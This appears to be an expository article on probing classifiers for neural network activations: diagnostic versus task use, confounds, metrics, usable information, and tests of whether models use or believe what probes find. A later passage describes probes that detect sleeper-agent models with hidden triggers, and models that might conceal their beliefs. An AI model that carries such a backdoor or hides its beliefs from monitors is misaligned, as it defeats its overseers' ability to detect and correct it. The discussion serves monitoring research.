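# What probe results can be used for: learning about a model and serving later tasks

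## What a probe is and two ways to use its results

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. For example, they might run a few thousand sentences through a language model, save the activations, label each sentence true or false, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on sentences it has not seen, the activations contain information that correlates with whether a sentence is true.

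*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing to neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s began using recordings of brain activity to predict what a person was looking at. Several groups applied the method to artificial networks around 2016. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, describes probes as among the most widely used tools in the field.

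People use probes for two purposes. Some want to learn about the network. Others want to perform a task, such as catching dangerous requests, and use a probe because it takes little compute. A probe can be useful for one purpose and worthless for the other.

### Activations, layers and training

A neural network produces its output in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer outputs one vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in current models) for each token.

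Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the notation that much of the field uses. The original model, f: x ↦ ŷ, maps an input x to an output ŷ and is trained on an original dataset D_O. Its activations at layer l are f_l(x). The probe, g: f_l(x) ↦ ẑ, maps those activations to a prediction ẑ of a property z. Researchers train and test g on a probing dataset D_P, which contains inputs x paired with labels z. In Belinkov's example, f classifies text as positive or negative, while g predicts parts of speech from the activations at one of f's layers.

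The probe's performance, PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), depends on the probe g, the model f, and the two datasets D_O and D_P. Changing any of them can change an accuracy such as 87.8%.

The property z can be a fact about the input, the world or what the model is going to do. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) has examples of the last two. One probe predicts the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and another predicts the answer the model will pick. A third probe, which predicts whether a model's reply is safe, is trained on labels from a separate language model, so it learns to match those labels even where they are wrong.

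Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the training of a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They run each labelled prompt through the language model and save the activations at one layer near the middle, which gives a vector x_j for each of the n tokens. The simplest probe they consider is linear. It has a weight vector w, as long as each x_j, and a single number b, and it computes

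s = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j + b  and then  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The first step multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products, averages over the tokens and adds b. The second maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b, but not f, to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as p moves away from the correct label. When a new prompt arrives, the probe computes p from the model's activations, and the system treats the prompt as an attack if p is above a threshold τ. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

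A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. It can detect patterns that no single weighted sum captures, which both helps and complicates interpreting the result.

### Score, predictions and direction

A probing study produces a score, a set of predictions and, if the probe is linear, a direction. Later work can use any of these without the others.

The **probe score** is the probe's performance over a whole test set, for example its accuracy. (Papers often also use "score" for the number p or s on a single input; below, that number is called the probe's output.) Researchers can train one probe per layer and compare the scores to see where in the network a property is easiest to read. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this as localization by comparison. Scores can also help researchers choose between whole models.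 Belinkov and co-workers proposed using them to pick a translation system for a particular language, though Belinkov knew of few cases in which probing had led to a better model.

A **probe prediction** concerns one input and can trigger an action. A service can block a request or send it to a slower, more careful classifier. A reasoning model can stop early once a probe predicts that its answer is already correct, which saves computation. Developers can also reward a model during training based on what a probe predicts about its behaviour. All of these uses depend on the probe being right about the inputs it receives, and its score on other inputs is only indirect evidence of that.

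The **probe direction** is the weight vector w, which has as many entries as the activation vector and so defines a direction in activation space. Adding a positive multiple of w to the activations raises the probe's output by construction. If it also changes what the model writes, the direction can be used for steering. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used probe directions for intervention as well as measurement. High probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model's text will change in the intended way, so researchers have to test this.

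### Diagnostic use and task use

Diagnostic use means drawing a conclusion about the probed model from a probe's results. Task use means using the probe's score, predictions or direction for a further task. Diagnostic use dominated the early literature. More recently, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), researchers have increasingly used probe-like techniques for control.

Diagnostic use fails when the researcher draws a false conclusion about the model, even if the probe is accurate. The risk grows with the strength of the claim. A score reliably above chance is enough to show that some linear probe can predict a property from layer 12. It is a stronger claim that the model represents the property, and a still stronger one that the model uses the property to produce its answers. Belinkov points out that a probe alone cannot establish this last claim, because the model f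 and the probe g are trained separately, so g can succeed even if f does not use the information. Experiments that alter the activations can test whether f uses it. A low score can also mislead, because the property may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that the property is absent.

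Task use fails when the task is done badly. For example, a monitor may miss attacks or raise more false alarms than its operators can handle, the model with the best score may perform worse than one that scored lower, or steering may push the text the wrong way. What the probe detects doesn't matter in itself. The probe should be compared with other methods that do the same job with similar resources, and these can be very simple. If a classifier that counts words in the prompt, without using the activations, does as well as the probe, there was little reason to train the probe.

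A probe can also fail at the task even when every conclusion about the model is correct. Suppose a probe gets 60% right on a very large test set, half positive and half negative. The property is almost certainly decodable, but the probe would be a poor filter because it gets 40% of the examples wrong.

The word "downstream" is ambiguous in this literature. When Ivanova and colleagues ask whether a feature is available to "downstream" computations, they mean the later layers of the same network. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) use the word similarly for the brain, where in their view a claim about representation implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. But in Belinkov and most of machine learning, a "downstream task" is a further task that someone uses the representations for. A statement that a probe's finding "matters downstream" could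 therefore be about mechanism or usefulness, an ambiguity that the terms "later layers" and "later tasks" avoid.

### A probe that reads only negation

A probe meant to detect false statements might instead learn to check whether a sentence contains a negation. It would correctly flag "Paris is not in France" and pass "Paris is in France". But it would also flag "Paris is not in Spain", which is true, and pass "Paris is in Spain", which is false.

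Suppose a probe labels a sentence false whenever it contains a negation, and we test it on 1,000 sentences, half of them false. If 450 of the 500 false sentences contain a negation and only 50 of the 500 true ones do, negation and falsehood agree in 90% of cases. The probe labels 450 false sentences and 450 true ones correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. On a second collection of 1,000 sentences, where negation and falsehood agree in half of the cases, the same probe labels 250 false sentences and 250 true ones correctly, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Its accuracy equals the rate at which negation and falsehood agree, because it is right exactly when they do.

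The first result may be good enough for task use. If an editor wants to pull likely falsehoods out of a stream of sentences that keeps resembling the first collection, the probe finds nine in ten of them, and the editor has no reason to care how. The probe becomes less reliable if the stream comes to resemble the second collection.

For diagnostic use, the probe's 90% accuracy is not evidence that the model represents falsehood, because a model that represented negation but not falsehood would have produced the same result. The model might represent falsehood well, but this probe would not have revealed it. The probe does show that negation can be decoded from the model. Its accuracy on the first collection doesn't reveal the problem, but its accuracy of zero on the 100 sentences that are either negated or false, but not both, does.

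Real probes are usually less pure than this. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes for negative sentiment in Amazon reviews on two language models, using training data in which negation agreed with negative sentiment 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Klein then had a language model rewrite reviews to add or remove a negation without changing the opinion ("doesn't work" became "fails"), and measured how far the probe's output moved as a fraction of the average gap between its outputs for negative and positive reviews. Even after training at 90% agreement, the most accurate probes moved by only 0.03 to 0.12 of the gap, so they were mostly detecting sentiment.

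Other irrelevant features shifted probe outputs more. First-person wording ("I would recommend" against "Would recommend") is almost unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, but when Klein made the two agree in 90% of the training data, changing the wording moved the outputs of equally accurate probes by up to a quarter of the gap. In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the distraction was the opinion of the food. On one of the two models, rewriting only the remarks about food shifted the "service" output by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap, in probes that were statistically tied for the best accuracy. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, because language models judged which rewrites were clean and did not agree with each other very well. The pattern is hard to dismiss, though, because most of the systematic effect vanished when the training data no longer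 tied the two features together.

Something close to the pure case occurs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an earlier finding that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, that simple word counts did equally well, and that both broke down on new kinds of data.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but for most jobs some kinds of mistake matter more than others. The **false positive rate** is the share of negative cases that a classifier wrongly flags, and the **false negative rate** is the share of positive cases that it misses. If false sentences count as the positives, both rates are 10% on the first collection above and 50% on the second.

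Raising the threshold τ lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so choosing τ requires deciding which mistake is worse. Kramár and colleagues deal with harmful requests that look much like ordinary defensive security work, and they choose thresholds with a measure that puts the most weight on false alarms on benign traffic. False alarms are a bigger problem when the thing being detected is rare. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 sentences are false and both error rates stay at 10%. The probe then catches 90 falsehoods but also flags 990 true sentences, so only one flag in twelve is correct even though accuracy is still 90%.

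**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The negation probe gets 0.9 on the first collection and 0.5 on the second.

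Klein shows that even a perfect AUROC does not settle the diagnostic question. Let T be 1 if the target property is present and 0 if not, and define N the same way for an irrelevant feature. Compare a probe that outputs T with one that outputs T + αN, where 0 < α < 1. The second probe gives every positive case at least 1 and every negative case at most α, so both probes rank all positive cases above all negative ones and have an AUROC of 1. But only the second probe's output depends on N.

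**Calibration** is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted thing occurs. If a calibrated probe outputs 0.9 for a large group of sentences, about 90% of them are false. Halving every output would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC. The negation probe would be calibrated on the first collection if it gave 0.9 to sentences with a negation and 0.1 to the rest. On the second collection, the correct probability for both groups is 0.5, so the probe would be badly overconfident, and you couldn't tell from its outputs alone.

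### Five goals for a probe, and the design each calls for

"Diagnostic use" covers several kinds of question, and a probe that suits one can be unsuitable for another. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish five research goals and connect each to two design choices. The first is the direction of the mapping. A decoder predicts features from activations, as in all the examples so far, while an encoder predicts activations from features. The second is how complex the mapping may be.

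| Goal | Mapping | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a feature is predictable at all | Decoder | No limit |
| Find out which of several feature sets fits the activations best | Encoder | No strict limit, with care |
| Find targets for causal interventions | Either | No limit |
| Find out whether later layers could use a feature | Decoder | Limited to what those layers could plausibly read |
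| Discover how the network arranges a feature | Usually a decoder | The simpler, the more informative |

Mere predictability is the goal closest to task use. One example from neuroscience is predicting clinical disorders from brain data. For this goal, limiting the probe's complexity would only reduce its accuracy. But the probe's success reveals little about any particular layer. Whatever can be decoded from a late layer can in principle be decoded from an earlier one, because the model computes the late layer from the earlier one. Neuroscientists call this the problem of decoding from the retina. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognizes objects.

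When comparing feature sets, an encoder has the advantage of showing how much of the activity each set accounts for. A decoder might recover both sounds and grammar from a layer that mostly tracks sounds, and only an encoder would show that sounds account for more of the activity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) is a recent attempt at this, using a probe that reconstructs a language model's activations. But the comparison has to be fair. A set that lists every letter of every word will almost certainly account for more of the activity than a set of grammatical labels, and we would learn little from that result.

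When researchers use a probe for interventions, the probe only locates patterns. Researchers then erase or alter those patterns and observe how the model changes. The change may not show where the model uses the information. If the model gets worse after researchers remove part-of-speech information from an early layer, the processing that needed it may still happen several layers later.

The usual preference for linear probes comes from asking what later layers could use, with a linear readout as a proxy for what the next stage could easily extract. Ivanova and colleagues consider this proxy reasonable in many cases but not safe, since most transformations between the layers of a language model are nonlinear. One alternative is to measure how complex a mapping has to be, to estimate how easily later layers could extract the information rather than only whether they could. When the goal is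 to discover structure, simplicity also matters because the form of the mapping is itself the hypothesis. For example, an early probing study found that object classes become more linearly separable in the deeper layers of an image classifier, a pattern that an arbitrarily complex probe would not have revealed.

### The same distinction in brain research

Neuroscientists encountered the difference between these two uses before machine learning researchers did. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. Their main example is a 2006 contest in Pittsburgh, where entrants received brain scans of people watching films and had to predict how those people had rated the film segments for things like objects, sounds and emotions. The winners were a team of data scientists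 who said they had not known much about the brain. Many of the locations their classifier used were in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, and in other places associated with physiological noise in brain scans. The classifier may well have been picking up head movements. It predicted the ratings better than any other entry but was almost useless for understanding the brain. The following year, the organizers added a separate prize for contributions to that understanding.

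Hebart and Baker set different standards of success for decoding used for prediction and decoding used for interpretation. Prediction requires the highest possible accuracy on new data, and the source of the information hardly matters as long as it generalizes. For interpretation, low accuracy is enough if it is reliably better than chance, but researchers have to rule out confounds, which are other variables that could produce the same result. For example, head movement that always accompanies a certain kind of scene helps a decoder predict the scene, but it is a confound when researchers interpret the result.

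The clearest case of using decoding results only for a task is the brain–machine interface, which turns neural recordings into movements of a cursor or an artificial limb. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, observe that the engineers who build these interfaces draw no conclusions about neural function from their decoders, and argue that neuroscientists who do draw such conclusions are typically no more justified than the engineers would be. In one of their examples, ranking two visual areas by how well decoders read the direction of motion from them would get the areas' roles backwards. Decoders do better with the primary visual cortex than with an area known as MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode that direction and fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

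For other studies, it is unclear which kind of success they achieved. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014) discusses a decoder that used scans pooled across eight studies to predict 22 mental concepts in people it had not been trained on. However, the training and test scans came from the same experimental protocols, so the decoder may have been recognizing the experiment rather than the concept, the same problem that negations caused for the negation probe.

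The two uses can overlap. Hebart and Baker accept that a prediction can and should use a non-neural signal, such as head movement, if that signal is present in all the relevant datasets. But while a predictive model is still being developed, people may not yet know whether it is. Finding out where the information comes from can then help even someone who cares only about the predictions.

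## Arguments about what a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but researchers disagree about how much more it shows. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "information", whose precise mathematical meaning is awkward to apply to probing.

### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose that a probe estimates the mutual information between a property z and the activations h:

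I(z;h) = H(z) − H(z|h).

The entropy H(z) is the uncertainty about z before anyone looks at the activations, and the conditional entropy H(z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin flip. Nobody can calculate H(z|h) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p(z|h), but a probe provides a bound. If the probe assigns probabilities q(z|h), its expected cross-entropy is

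H_q(z|h) = H(z|h) + E[KL(p‖q)].

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(z) − H_q(z|h) is never more than I(z;h). Better probes have a smaller divergence and give a tighter bound.

So anyone who wants to measure the information should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because they worried that a powerful one would learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had encoded. Control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, were one response to this worry. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction because, in their framework, learning to predict z from h is the same as finding the information about z in h.

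They tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google, with parts of speech as the property. In English the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's representations contain an estimated 3.38 bits or so of information about the tags. Most of that information comes from the words alone. A probe given fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence, left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so access to the context added 0.16 bits.

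The difficulty with this approach is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on x can increase the information about z. A layer's activations f_l(x) are the result of such a calculation, so I(z;f_l(x)) ≤ I(z;x). Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the two quantities are equal. We therefore know, before training any probe, that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how far English sentences determine their parts of speech, which is a fact about English. The argument, which formalizes the point about decoding from the retina, applies equally to a network with random weights, provided that it also gives different inputs different activations.

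The same experiments show that real probes are imperfect. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimate of mutual information for BERT was no higher than the estimate for fastText. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's activations and 0.23 with fastText's vectors. The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT, because BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probe could not learn this mapping from the data it had. The experiment therefore partly measured how hard the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously. Their argument for bigger probes is valid, but bigger probes give better estimates of a quantity that hardly depends on the model.

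### The exclusive-or case

A small example shows the difference between information being present and being extractable. Suppose a layer's activations are two independent numbers, h = (a, b), each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let the property z be a XOR b (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1.

| a | b | z = a XOR b | Prediction of the rule "a + b > 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
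| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The activations determine z completely, so H(z|h) = 0 and I(z;h) = 1 bit, the maximum possible. But neither activation alone provides any information about z. Given only a, for example, the two values of z are still equally likely.

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 if the result is positive. It gets the two middle rows right only if w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It gets the first and last rows right only if c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four rows right, an accuracy of 75%.

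Ordinary training doesn't even find that rule. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, minimizes cross-entropy loss, and the minimum here is at w₁ = w₂ = c = 0, where the probe outputs 0.5 for every input. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is the average of (p − z) times that weight's input. For w₁, only the rows with a = 1 count, and p − z is −0.5 in one and +0.5 in the other, so they sum to zero. The same cancellation happens for w₂ and c. Because the loss is convex, a point where every derivative is zero is the global minimum. The loss there is exactly 1 bit, compared with about 1.13 bits for the 75% rule with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −0.5, whose output is furthest from 0.5 on the row it gets wrong. A researcher who trains the standard probe therefore gets an AUROC of 0.5, even though the activations determine z.

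Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that fits such cases. They choose a family V of predictors that someone is able to use, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected penalty that any member of V can approach:

H_V(z|h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](z)].

They define H_V(z|∅) in the same way for predictors that do not see h. The usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference:

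I_V(h → z) = H_V(z|∅) − H_V(z|h).

V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that access to h never makes prediction worse. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

In the exclusive-or case, if V is the set of all logistic regressions on a and b, the uncertainty is 1 bit with or without h, so the usable information is zero. If the regressions can also use the product ab, the penalty can get as close to zero as we like, because z = a + b − 2ab. The usable information is then 1 bit, even though the activations are the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information and low usable information.

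Usable information can also grow as a network processes its input. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, but most readers can learn something only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, if the layer after h computes a XOR b and stores it as a single number, the information a linear probe can use rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Comparing usable information across layers can therefore reveal something about what the network computes that mutual information could not.

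The drawback is that someone has to choose V, and the right choice, like the right complexity for a probe, depends on the goal. Two hidden units in the later layers would be enough to compute exclusive or, since z = max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1), so zero usable information for linear probes would be poor evidence that the model cannot use z. Someone who only wanted a monitor would get perfect predictions by switching to a small nonlinear probe, but would not learn whether the model ever computes the exclusive or. A very large V is a problem for both purposes, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove for finite-sample estimates grows with the complexity of V.

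### Harding's criteria for representation

Usable information measures what a probe could extract from the activations, not whether the model itself uses the property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions for representing a property that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and works out how to test each with probes. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

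The information condition is easy to test. It holds if some probe has a low enough cross-entropy loss on held-out inputs, because Pimentel and colleagues' bound then guarantees a certain amount of mutual information. An ordinary probing result establishes only this condition.

Showing that a model uses information about a property z requires an intervention. The experimenter reduces the information about z in the activations, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. But nobody knows how the later layers extract this information, if they do, so it isn't obvious what would count as reducing it for them. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The intervention must make the predictions of z less certain for every probe that is both successful and a plausible stand-in, while probes for other properties keep roughly the same predictions.

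The output must also get worse in a way that fits the removed property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time, and the experimenter removes information about whether the subject is singular. If the model then produced each word 50% of the time, that would suggest it had used the information. A shift to "was" 99% of the time would not suggest this, even if performance fell just as far, because "was" is also singular.

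Misrepresentation matters because people want to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. To test for it, the experimenter takes an input that the model gets wrong and changes the activations so that the probes predict the correct label. If the activations misrepresented the property, the output should improve. Harding gives the example of a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. BERT may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that the part-of-speech probes shift towards "noun" should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical".

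No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because researchers cannot train every plausible probe or hold every other property constant. Harding therefore suggests training several probes, choosing a finite set of properties to control for, and accepting that the evidence comes in degrees. Training more probes would not resolve some conflicts. In the exclusive-or case, a and b together make up the whole of h, so an experimenter cannot change z without changing a or b. The experimenter would need another test, such as flipping both numbers at once, which preserves z. If the output changes when either number flips alone but not when both flip, it depends on the exclusive or.

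The choice of stand-ins also matters. Harding provisionally suggests using linear ones. But no linear probe succeeds on the exclusive or, so an intervention would have no successful stand-ins to satisfy, and any intervention would count as removing the information. An experimenter who then saw no effect on the output might wrongly conclude that the model does not use z.

### When a representation counts as a belief

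Probes for truth raise a special version of this problem, because researchers often want to know what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work well for language models. An economist can offer bets to find out how likely someone thinks rain is, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person's brain.

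Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly correct on questions whose answers the model should know. The rationale is that if it is worth attributing beliefs to a model at all, true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. But the test can include only settled, unambiguous facts, and there the true statements tend to be the ones that are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked either of those properties instead of truth would score about the same. Herrmann and Levinstein had already found truth probes that did well on plain statements but failed on negated ones.

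Coherence means that a probe's readings are logically consistent. If the probe assigns a high probability to "Paris is in France", it should assign a low one to "Paris is not in France". It should also work on compound sentences and give the same reading for a paraphrase. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to show that a probe has found beliefs, because many other things are coherent too, such as what would be true in some imaginary world.

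Uniformity means that the same decoder works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A representation would fail this standard if the model used one direction for truth in both subjects but reversed it between them, even if a separate probe for each subject was accurate. Use means that the representation guides the model's outputs, which is close to Harding's condition of the same name.

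These standards face objections from two sides. Some sceptics hold that a language model cannot know anything, because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses the goal of training with the way the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. This is a good reply to the claim that models could not have beliefs, but it is not evidence that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no representation that meets their standards.

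Other researchers think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to models but that probes are unnecessary for finding them. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behaviourist view and infers a model's beliefs from its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and uses them as a baseline for measuring lies. It reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, since models did little except output text.

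*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) weakens that doubt. It tests whether attributed beliefs predict a model's decisions in screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It finds that the probabilities models state when asked are relatively good measurements of belief, especially in highly capable models. If asking works that well, researchers need evidence that a belief probe adds something. The most obvious use for a probe is on a model with a reason to hide its beliefs, since such a model could consistently give false answers. But the probe would have to work while the model is concealing something, and good results on cooperative answers don't establish that.

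### Whether task use needs a claim about the model

An operator who wants a filter may not need to know whether the model represents, uses or believes what the probe reads. The probe's error rate on a random, correctly labelled test sample estimates its error rate in use, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source. If a probe gets 90% right on 1,000 such test inputs, the standard error is about one percentage point.

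The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that a probe can work as a safety filter without explaining the model's mechanism, because the filter only needs the information to be present in the activations. Its example is "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took contrasting pairs of prompts, in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and calculated the average difference in activations between them. Projecting new activations onto the resulting direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

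MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the probe worked because triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would separate them. If that is right, the result gives little reason to trust the probe on a model whose activations differ less when it behaves dangerously. The survey describes the filter's job as detecting "encoded deceptive intent", which is a much stronger description than the AUROC supports, and elsewhere it lists evaluating a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use. These positions are compatible if the probe is used only to flag cases for further checks. An operator who judges a model safe because the probe flagged nothing is assuming that the probe would have detected any dangerous behaviour.

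More generally, a test set estimates how often the probe's prediction matches z under one distribution of inputs, P. An operator who uses the probe on another distribution, P′, needs to know how often they match under P′, and data from P alone can't establish that. The operator has to assume that whatever connects the prediction to z will persist. With the negation probe, the operator relies on false sentences continuing to contain negations, perhaps without ever having thought about negation.

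Harding's information condition does not provide this assurance. The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that a correlation hold for a single reason and not by coincidence, and Harding takes success on unseen inputs to show that a correlation meets this requirement. But the unseen inputs come from the same task as the training inputs, so the negation probe would pass this test too.

Relying on a probe in untested conditions assumes something about what the probe reads, but often something weaker than a claim about representation. A probe that identifies a prompt's language could stay reliable on every new topic even if the model's later layers ignored the language. The operator needs to know what drives the probe's output and whether it will still accompany the target in the new conditions. Whether the model uses it matters here only if the task is to change the model's behaviour.

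Lie detection is harder to separate from claims about the model, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A detector that reads whether a statement is true and one that reads whether the model believes it will agree on every statement if the test covers only facts the model knows. But the truth detector would flag every sincere mistake as a lie, and the belief detector would flag none. Labelled examples of sincere mistakes would reveal this difference and let the operator judge a detector by its predictions. However, to label a mistake as sincere, somebody first has to establish what the model believed, so the evaluation still depends on a claim about the model.

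Establishing a claim about the model would not guarantee that the probe succeeds at its task either. Harding's tests are relative to a set of inputs, so a model could represent and use a property on those inputs but encode it differently on others. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, uniformity is the most relevant to this risk. An operator can test it by training a probe on some topics and measuring its errors on others, without deciding whether the model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that trusting a system does not always require measuring its beliefs, for example if it already provides robust and reliable estimates of its own uncertainty.

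## Experiments on whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers use controls and interventions to draw conclusions about a model from a probe's score. Controls separate what the activations contribute to the score from what the probe contributes, and interventions change the activations. The best-known examples date from 2018 to 2020 and concern networks much smaller than current language models. Their numerical results are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the experimental designs.

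### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. Their control task replaces the real tags with random ones:

1. For every distinct word in the text, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
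2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, so that "run" might count as a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train the same type of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe must memorize which tag belongs to which word. Memorizing works on new sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. **Selectivity** is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

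| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe can memorize almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a point and nearly quadruples its selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help.

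On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the large nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but got 89.0% right on the real task. The larger probe's extra 3.3 points could come from syntactic information that ELMo stores in a nonlinear form or from the probe's own learning, and selectivity doesn't distinguish between the two.

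Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4, against 26.0 at the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it more. This is plausible but not proven, because the control measures how easily a probe could memorize words, not how much the part-of-speech probe did so.

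Critics have objected to the control task itself. Pimentel and colleagues point out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in a control task. The ideal model for a control task therefore only memorizes each word's tag, which makes the task a poor match for real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. If the activations identify the word, and the word determines the random tag, then the activations also encode the tag. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, such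 as truth.

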